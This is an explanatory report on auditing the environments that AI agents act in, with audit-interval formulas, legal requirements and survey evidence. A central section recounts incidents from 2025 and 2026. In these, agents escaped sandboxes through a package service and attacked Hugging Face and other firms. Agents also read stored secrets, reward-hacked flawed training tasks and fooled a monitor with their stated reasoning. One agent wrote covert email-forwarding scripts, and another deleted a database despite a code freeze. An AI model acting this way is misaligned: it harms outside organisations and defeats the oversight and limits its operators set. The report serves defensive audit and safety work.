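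If a repair takes *D* months on average, the total also includes *rD* hazards that the organisation knows about but hasn't fixed. The shop took about six weeks to close the refund path the first time. At four hazards a month, repairs that slow would add about 5.5 open hazards, however often the auditors came. The shop might therefore gain more by speeding up repairs than by paying for another audit.

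The number of hazards an audit finds is a poor guide to its quality. Because 12 hazards arise between quarterly audits, each audit will find an average of 12 in the long run, whether its chance of finding each open hazard, *p*, is 0.7 or 0.3. But an average of 34 hazards will be open at any time if *p* is 0.3, compared with 11 if it is 0.7.

To estimate *p*, the shop could ask two teams to audit the same agent separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 hazards, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, so its *p* is about 0.6. This estimate will be too high if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of hazard.

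If the audit can't detect a hazard at all, *p* is zero and 1/*p* has no finite value. Such hazards accumulate for as long as the system runs. If one in ten of the shop's new hazards is undetectable, the shop gains about five a year and will have more than 14 after three years, even with weekly audits. Removing old tools will eliminate some of them by accident. To find the rest, the shop needs a different audit method or different auditors.

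The formula also counts a misspelled report title and an open route to customers' cards as one hazard each, so the shop should calculate the figure separately for serious hazards. If it decides that it can tolerate an average of five, for example, it can rearrange the formula to find the interval:

*T* = 5 / (4 × 0.93) ≈ 1.3 months

That means an audit about every six weeks. The review of changes described above could extend the interval to about ten weeks. But an average of five doesn't show how long it would take someone to exploit one of them, so a path that could cause serious and irreversible harm needs a barrier in the meantime.

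### Who should carry out the audit?

The people who run an agent know the most about it. The developer remembers which account he reused, and someone in finance may be the only person who remembers the refund job. The process safety rule requires a compliance audit every three years, and even that audit must include at least one person who knows the process. The rule doesn't require anyone from outside the company to take part in the audit or in the hazard analysis.

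But the developer may not want to find a hazard that he created and would have to fix. And if he never imagined, when he built the tool, that another program might react to a new file, he won't look for such a program now. However honest he is, his *p* for that kind of hazard is close to zero.

An internal audit or security team is less attached to the design than the people who built the agent. It can usually get access to the systems without a new contract, and it may know how other departments use the same accounts. Its independence depends on whom it reports to. If the manager who promised to launch the agent by Christmas also sets the team's budget, the auditors may hesitate to recommend a delay. A shop with eight employees may have no such team, but someone who didn't build the agent can still repeat the tests.

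Outside auditors have usually seen other companies' agents, so they may recognise a hazard that everyone at the shop overlooks. They can also report bad news without hurting their chances of promotion at the shop. But they may spend their first few days learning what the shop's systems do, and they won't find out about the refund job unless they ask someone in finance.

The formula shows why an outside audit can be useful even if it finds fewer hazards overall. One new hazard in ten, or 0.4 a month, is one that the shop's own auditors never see. If outsiders come once a year and find half of those, the average number of these hazards open is 0.4 × 12 × (1/0.5 − 0.5), or about 7. That is still a lot, but it doesn't grow every year. An outside team with the same methods and assumptions as the shop's staff wouldn't provide this benefit.

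Outside auditors may not be independent, since the company they audit usually pays them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, contains some safeguards that a company could copy. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The report has to describe the auditors' methods and the information they reviewed, list the people involved and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor has to sign it.

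Even with these safeguards, the company still chooses the auditor, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year has a reason to be lenient. The company could reduce this incentive by signing a multi-year contract that it can't cancel because of an unwelcome finding, or by having its board choose the auditor. Changing auditors periodically would bring in new assumptions, but each new team would have to learn the systems from scratch.

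Outside auditors also need to see confidential material. The process safety rule requires employers to give hazard analysts and compliance auditors the information they need, even if it is a trade secret, though employers may require them to sign confidentiality agreements. The Illinois senate's text similarly gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying or require auditors to read documents on its premises. The shop could offer its auditors similar terms, but it couldn't make its ticket supplier do so unless the contract gave it that right.

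The shop can combine these groups. Its developers could run the nightly comparison and review changes, and an employee from another department could repeat some of their tests each quarter. Once a year, an outside auditor could search the map independently and interview the people who know the systems. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regular third-party reviews of privileged architectures, but doesn't specify how often. This division of work is based on the arguments above, not on a trial that compared audit teams for AI agents.

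A language model could help by reading logs or preparing the list of accounts to review. The PCI Security Standards Council accepts such uses in its AI guidance, but warns that the worst outcome would be a system that keeps reporting that everything is fine when it isn't. Somebody therefore has to check samples of the original records. The council also advises against letting AI systems give management-level approval, because they can't take responsibility. An agent might prepare the six-monthly access review, but a manager would have to sign it.

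### What does the law require?

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits connected with AI models, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and the annual audits start on 1 January 2028. The audit requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which the senate's text defines as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not require a shop that uses one of their models in its support agent to audit anything.

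Each developer has to publish a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and the auditor examines whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for frameworks. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. This is mainly an audit of the developer's policies and how well it follows them, so an auditor could do it without listing every account that an agent can reach.

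However, the law may apply to the environment of the developer's own agents. Under the senate's text, the framework must cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. To judge whether the controls work, an auditor might have to examine the networks and accounts that internal agents use. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

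Under the same text's definition of catastrophic risk, a single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Many of the hazards in this kind of audit would fall outside this definition. For example, a wrongly configured account might let an agent delete a hospital's appointments without coming close to either threshold.

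The public may not see everything the auditors find. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, but may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper notes that the law gives state agencies no explicit right to the unredacted report. The senate's text requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but exempts those reports from public disclosure requests. A company that uses the model therefore couldn't count on learning about an incident in time to repeat its own audit.

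In July 2026, DLA Piper described the Illinois law as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. Similar laws in California and New York required developers to produce frameworks and reports, but not to undergo these audits. Virginia had told officials to study whether independent verification organisations were feasible, and two members of Congress had released a draft bill to have the federal government license them. Later state and federal laws may have made this account out of date.

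The European Union's AI Act also covers organisations that use AI systems. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, and organisations that use one will have to monitor it and keep the logs they control. Monitoring a system in use is closer to auditing the agent's environment than auditing a developer's policies is. But an ordinary shop's support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

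Older rules may apply more directly to an agent's environment. The PCI Security Standards Council states that AI systems within the scope of PCI DSS, an industry standard, must meet its requirements. If the shop's agent can affect systems that handle card data, the shop may therefore have to review the agent's accounts even though no AI law requires it. The process safety rule, which is federal law, would on a plain reading apply if a chemical company let an agent adjust the controls of a covered process. The company would be changing that process's technology or procedures, so it would have to consider the effect on safety before connecting the agent.

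## What did the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about the environments in which agents acted?

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, which builds software from customers' descriptions, deleted a customer's live database. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. By his account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that a rollback couldn't restore the records, but he tried one and it worked.

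The freeze that Lemkin thought protected his data existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. Checking the agent's effective permissions would have revealed this access before the deletion, and a practice restoration would have shown him that he could recover his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised two technical limits in place of instructions: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing any code.

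This was ordinary work with no attacker involved, and most public information about it comes from Lemkin's and Masad's posts. The incidents of 2026 are better documented but less ordinary. In most of them, AI companies or their partners were testing how well models could attack computers, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. A shop's support agent has a very different task, so these cases are more useful for learning how an environment can fail than for estimating how often one will.

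### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI uses an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, it was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report on the incident that followed, published that August, describes how its engineers had designed the environment. Each agent worked in an isolated container with no direct internet access. Agents often need to install software, so the containers could reach an internal package service, which supplied copies of packages from public libraries. Many workloads logged in to this service with the same account.

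The package service was partly a safeguard, because it meant the containers didn't have to contact public libraries directly. But it could fetch files from outside, so it connected the agents to the internet. A map like the shop's would have shown one arrow from the agents to the package service and another from the service to the internet. Agents could also leave files on the service for other agents to read, and they used it as a message board with nothing more than the shared account.

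In July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package service to reach the internet. They looked for the answers to their tasks at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly, 14 of them in a dataset on the company's own platform, and then exploited weaknesses in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the production server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

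On 19 July, agents also read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the store that OpenAI used for its own research environment. Some of these belonged to the tool that monitored the environment for intrusions. According to OpenAI, this activity didn't contribute to the attack on Hugging Face, but it triggered the alert that started OpenAI's main response.

An auditor at OpenAI could have asked what the agents would be able to reach if the package service failed. The auditor could not have listed Hugging Face's weaknesses in advance, because they were in another company's systems, but a map that stopped at OpenAI's own network would have left out the part where outsiders were harmed.

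The evaluation tasks were themselves a hazard. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and the researchers who created the set had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A task that no model had solved was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. Agents that couldn't solve a task as intended kept looking for another way. An inventory of tools and accounts wouldn't reveal unsolvable tasks, but someone could have found many candidates by checking past results for tasks that no model had solved.

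### The warnings before the attack

Staff at OpenAI saw signs of the problem on several occasions.

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to reach outside systems through the package service in June |
| 27 June | An alert that led to an evaluation whose agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network | The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation |
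| 5 July | An outage, followed by evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the service | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted its use; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |

Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July.

In substantial repairs on 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared account from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and limited the requests agents could make. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but the agents soon found another route.

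A hazard log might have helped here if the entry had read "Agents can reach a service that can fetch from the internet" rather than "The package service has a flaw in its login functions". Staff closed the login flaw on 6 July, but the broader hazard stayed open, and recording it would have prompted them to ask what else could go wrong with the same service. The people who handled the outage might also have learned of the May sighting from the log. OpenAI says the message board and its significance weren't apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

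The June decision is easier to understand given that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack computers. The responders could have taken an alert about suspicious network activity as a sign that the evaluation was working as intended. They needed written rules that separated expected attacks from forbidden ones, and the authority to stop a run that broke those rules.

OpenAI also learned about the attack late. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's investigators first found evidence on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

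### OpenAI's four-part plan

OpenAI organised its changes under security and containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

It is tightening containment by restricting outbound connections across its research network and running high-risk code in stronger sandboxes. Two layers of network controls surround those sandboxes, so that a fault in one should not open a way out. It also removed the package service from the affected research environment. It has extended automated checks of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. Its alignment work aims to make models less likely to try to cheat or cross boundaries. Its incident response plan will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

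OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eight days before the technical report, gives some idea of the delays and extra computing involved. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and put its largest planned run on hold. A significant number of other workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to safer environments. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI also acknowledges that its earlier monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and didn't cover every training run or other use of a model with tools.

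OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This claim deserves some caution because it is the company's own retrospective estimate, and an alert in June had already failed to stop the evaluation. The new rule for responders may matter more. They are expected to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

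OpenAI also warns that checking security properties once isn't enough, because several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. This is the same problem as the shop's merged folders. OpenAI's remedy is to have AI agents test the boundaries continuously, which could find a new gap sooner than a quarterly audit, though somebody must still decide first which boundaries matter.

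### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days later, reported that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations in a third party's environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* names the third party as Irregular, a cybersecurity lab.

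In each exercise, a model had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, so it could reach the internet without getting past any barrier. An engineer could have found the error in a minute by trying to open an outside address from inside the environment, as in the network test described earlier.

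The incidents had different consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. An unreleased research model broke into an outside system, then stopped after identifying the system as real.

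In a fuller assessment that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Auditors normally check whether people can stop an agent. This case suggests they should also check whether the agent has a way to end a task it can't or shouldn't finish.

Records of the January incident existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models independently. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and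 found no other incident as severe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's evaluations. The testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking that the network was sealed would not have helped. They needed limits on what the model could do to outsiders once it was online.

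Configuration errors and exploited flaws also occurred elsewhere. An employee of the security company Forescout writes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed* that OpenAI disclosed separate cases in which models exceeded the intended boundaries of third-party test environments.

### Anthropic's rule for sealed sandboxes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that cyber evaluations should now run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and someone must verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic follows this rule internally. It has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to it, with exceptions for evaluations that need the internet.

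Before a run, partners should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape. They should do this offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, since agents often look for other routes when a target is offline or a task is broken.

Evaluators should tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the instruction still applies if someone leaves the network open. Anthropic suspects that being told, falsely, that it had no internet access may have led Claude to doubt whether the systems it found were real.

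Before these measures, Anthropic says, it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Monitors now check evaluations as they run and can end one that goes outside its scope.

### How much depended on the model?

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation, saying it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

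The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%.

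Those rates come from simulations, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. The rates still suggest that replacing a model can greatly change the risk in an unchanged environment. But Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That is a good reason for an auditor to fix the network first, whatever the developers are doing about the model.

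The same research found two barriers that failed together. Anthropic ran an offline language-model monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had written that its environment was simulated, and this reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The shop has the same weakness, because its employee approves whatever the reviewing model recommends.

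A different safeguard, which reviews actions before they run in Anthropic's coding product, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that transcript looked more like a normal exercise. An auditor who tested the safeguard only on the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

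### The audit of Anthropic's training environments

Months before it learned of these incidents, Anthropic had audited a different kind of environment, the tasks its models practise on during reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, a model exploits a flaw in such a task to score well without doing the task. For example, if a coding task checks only whether the tests pass, a model might alter the tests to earn the reward.

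By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that configuration errors in some runs had exposed models' private reasoning to the training process, which could teach a model to hide how it reaches a decision. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and the owners of each environment tested and repaired it.

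During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using. That figure includes reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors, so the share with reward hacking may be lower. Flagged environments could return only after being fixed and passing a new review. The freeze also kept the environments from changing while people examined them, which most audits can't do. A shop could rarely stop all changes for a month, but it could do so for a day or two around an annual audit.

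Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags of flawed environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the conditions for dismissing a flag. A similar rule for a hazard log could require a second person to agree before anyone closes an entry as a false alarm.

In a separate security effort that also began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But the company says the effort missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, so it did not cover the environments in which Claude was attacking real organisations.

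Some evidence suggests that flawed training environments affect later behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with known opportunities for cheating, and in simulations the model became willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a Claude model that Anthropic had trained to reward hack attacked in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. OpenAI also found in its own records that its models had sometimes earned rewards by probing their surroundings when the expected tools were missing or broken. Such probing increased over one of the training runs behind the research model.

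Anthropic suspects that its April work prevented worse incidents, but it can't know because it has no comparison case in which the same models were trained without the audit.

### The California lawsuit and later disclosures

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment before the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

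California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). According to the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 loss-of-control incidents public (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested these claims, and the alleged escapes were not necessarily all successful attacks.

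The complaint alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its environments, an agent in a training run left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. It says that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered an alert. If the complaint is right, detection had improved faster than the ability to stop a run. A timed drill would have measured how long OpenAI took to detect an escape and how long it took to stop the run.

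OpenAI disclosed a near miss two days after the lawsuit. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might come from training intended to help models resist prompt injections. An audit of the environment could have established whether the scripts would have worked, by checking whether the agent's account could send mail to that recipient, though it couldn't have predicted that the agent would write them.

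### Which audit step could have found each hazard?

The middle column of this table is a judgement made after the events, using the audit cycle described at the start.

| Incident | Step that could have found the hazard | Had somebody found it and not acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Map access: the agent could write to the live database | Partly. Lemkin saw the danger and relied on an instruction |
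| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Map access: the package service led outside. Test mitigations: look for other routes after the July repairs | Yes. Staff saw signs in May and June, and their July repairs left another route open |
| Anthropic's four incidents, from January 2026 | Test mitigations: try an outside address from inside the sandbox | Apparently not, though transcripts had recorded the January incident |
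| UK AI Security Institute, reported August 2026 | Identify hazards: ask what the model could do to outsiders with the access it had | The testers had granted the access deliberately |
| Anthropic's flawed training environments, April 2026 | Identify hazards: automated and human review did find many | In some cases. Reviewers dismissed correct flags |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Test mitigations: time how long it takes to stop a run | Allegedly. Detection took minutes and stopping took two hours |
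| OpenAI email scripts, disclosed November 2026 | Map access: check which recipients the account could reach | Unclear, and the agent sent nothing |

The table makes the hazards look more obvious than they were. The package service stands out on a diagram to someone who knows it led to Hugging Face, but an auditor in April would have seen it among many other services, most of which never caused trouble. OpenAI's responders also dealt with other alerts, and an outsider who doesn't know how many of those were false can't judge how unreasonable it was to let the June evaluation continue. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

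Most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own failures. They choose what to investigate and how to present it, and they may be facing lawsuits at the time. Outside checks help. CrowdStrike, a security company, validated key findings for OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessed the models' behaviour. Anthropic has given METR access to its transcripts and staff. Even a company trying to be accurate can get its first account wrong. Anthropic, for example, added an incident and withdrew an explanation within six weeks.

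The table also leaves out every environment in which nothing happened. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The firm cautions that disclosures from two laboratories don't establish a pattern across the industry. Other organisations may have run agents with open networks, shared accounts and broken tasks for years without having or noticing an incident. To estimate how much each hazard raises the risk, researchers would need to audit those environments too and count how often the same faults occur.

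## Do organisations carry out these audits, and do audits reduce harm?

In several 2026 surveys, about half of organisations reported doing each part of a hazard audit they were asked about, such as reviewing permissions before switching on an AI tool or checking an agent's actions afterwards. No survey from that year appears to have included a question about complete audits.

### What organisations report

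According to *State of M365 governance report 2026* (2026) by Syskit, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, the research firm Censuswide surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers between May and July. All worked at British or American organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before deploying tools such as Copilot. The others had done a partial review or none. This question covered AI tools in general, not just agents. The survey also found that 22% had a formal policy defining what agents may access.

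Delinea, which sells software for controlling accounts and privileges, surveyed IT and security leaders. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended. Fewer than one in five had caught their latest case of out-of-scope access as it happened. The article gives no sample size.

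*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. When asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

Cequence, another security company, commissioned a survey from Enterprise Management Associates. TechInformed reports that the survey covered 202 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and that 65% had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or access.

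All four surveys asked a broad question and a narrower one on the same subject.

| Survey | Broad question | Narrower question |
|---|---|---|
| Syskit | 83% are confident they know exactly who can access sensitive data | 4% could produce a full access report within an hour |
| Delinea, in Help Net Security | 99.7% have a formal policy on the data AI may access | About 51% check access against policy in real time |
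| The survey in Zorz | 84% claim visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action an agent takes |
| Cequence | 94% are confident their agents have no more access than they need | 33% give agents least-privilege access |

The narrower answers are closer to what an auditor would accept as evidence, but they don't prove that the broad ones are wrong. A company could control access well and still need a day to write the report. The sponsors also have a commercial interest in finding a gap, since Syskit, Delinea and Cequence sell products that would help close it. The executive who comments on Zorz's figures works for Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between systems.

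Small differences in a survey question can greatly change the result. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 65% of 1,754 senior leaders said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. Gravitee, which sells agent management software, surveyed 900 technology leaders for *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026) and found that only 6% could revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour. EY's question also counted halting an agent, which is easier than cancelling all its keys, and this may explain part of the difference. A timed drill at each organisation would have measured this ability better than either survey.

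The vendor Nudge Security collected data from its customers' systems instead of surveying them, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory or confidence. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports that, in this data, the median organisation with any agents had seven. More than half of those organisations had agents on two or more platforms, each with its own permission settings. The agents often worked through the account of the employee who built them, so the logs showed the employee's name. Customers of a company that finds hidden software may not be typical.

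### What regulators and public auditors found

Regulators and public auditors do not sell such products. The largest independent source on agents is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 105 firms completed the survey's full questionnaire and 80% of them had deployed agents. Although 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or similar principles, only about half reported periodic system reviews, and similar shares reported continuous monitoring and leakage testing.

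Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that checks on data risks were more common before deployment than after it. For their most important outside systems, 81% of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contracts. The results describe only the firms that took part. Most of their agents supported human decisions, and only 2% of firms had agents with broad autonomy, so some of the others may have seen little reason for frequent reviews.

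These answers are still self-reports, whereas public auditors usually ask for records. The Audit Office of New South Wales examined how ten government agencies govern AI of all kinds. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, all ten kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed. A questionnaire that asked only whether an agency kept a register would have produced a score of 100%. Four of 15 projects had no cyber risk assessment. In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the tax agency's inventory of AI applications omitted some uses.

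The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) reviewed large financial institutions in late 2025. IDM's *APRA Threatens Action Over AI Governance Failures* (2026) reports that the institutions had not yet adapted their management of accounts and access to AI agents. They relied mainly on written policy and after-the-event checks to control staff's use of unapproved AI. Their contracts with suppliers often gave them no right to audit and no notice when a model changed. An institution with such a contract could carry out every audit on schedule and still be unable to examine part of the environment.

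### Has anyone measured the effect?

No controlled study appears to have tested whether auditing an agent's environment reduces incidents. The surveys include a few comparisons between organisations with stronger and weaker controls, but their results are inconsistent.

EY found that 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Where an agent had attempted something incorrect, 77% of this group stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. The group contains only about 105 organisations, but a gap of 15 percentage points is probably too large to be chance. Organisations that can afford good monitoring may also have better engineers, which could explain some of the gap. Those with poor monitoring may believe they stopped every incorrect action because they didn't notice the rest, which would make the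 true gap larger. EY notes that its findings show correlation, not causation, and it counted monitoring and recovery controls rather than audits.

Gravitee found the opposite pattern across industries. Financial firms had the strongest controls but were also the most likely to report an incident in the past year, at 66% against 52% of all respondents. Strong controls probably don't cause incidents. Financial firms may attract more attackers, or they may notice more of what goes wrong. If auditing also makes people notice more, a study that counts reported incidents could make a useful audit look harmful.

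### Randomised inspections in California

The best evidence that inspections can prevent harm comes from physical workplaces. California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of those inspected with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

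The random choice matters because inspectors often visit after an accident. Injuries vary from year to year, so a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one even without an inspection. Simply comparing injuries before and after a visit would therefore overstate the effect of the inspection.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales or a firm's chances of survival. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each randomly assigned federal inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a similar reduction of about 9%. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented roughly twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.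 An organisation with many agents could likewise start by auditing the environments where it expects the most harm.

The general idea also applies to software. Someone from outside looks for hazards, and the owner has to deal with them. But California's inspectors could fine an employer. Tompa and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on enforcing workplace safety rules and found strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. The shop's internal auditors can't fine anyone, so the closest equivalent would be the authority to keep an agent switched off until its owner fixes a serious hazard.

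The inspectors also enforced standards based on decades of accidents, while auditors of agents have no agreed standard. The benefit of auditing agents may fade sooner, because an agent's environment usually changes faster than a workshop. But one corrected account template can protect every agent that uses it, whereas each machine needs its own guard. The effect could therefore be smaller or larger than 9%.

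### How well do people review access?

Researchers have more directly studied access reviews, the part of the audit with the longest history in computing. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who worked on these reviews. The interviewees described long lists, technical complexity, frequent repetition and human error. To judge an entry, a reviewer needed to know the person's job and why somebody had granted the access, but the list often omitted this information.

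Jaferian and colleagues then designed a screen that showed more of this context and compared it with two commercial systems in an experiment with 340 participants. With the new screen, reviewers were faster in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Agents make reviewers' lack of context worse. In Delinea's survey, only 36% of IT respondents could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 professionals, in which 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance ran that survey for Aembit, a company that sells access management for software. A reviewer who sees that a sales manager's account exported a customer list every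 night may not know that an agent did it, and has no obvious person to ask.

Reviewers also have a reason to approve everything. A manager who removes access that a colleague needs will get a complaint the same morning, but keeping access that nobody needs will probably cause no trouble while she is responsible for it. Time is also short. If she has two hours to review 400 entries, she has 18 seconds for each. There are few good measurements of how often reviewers approve the whole list.

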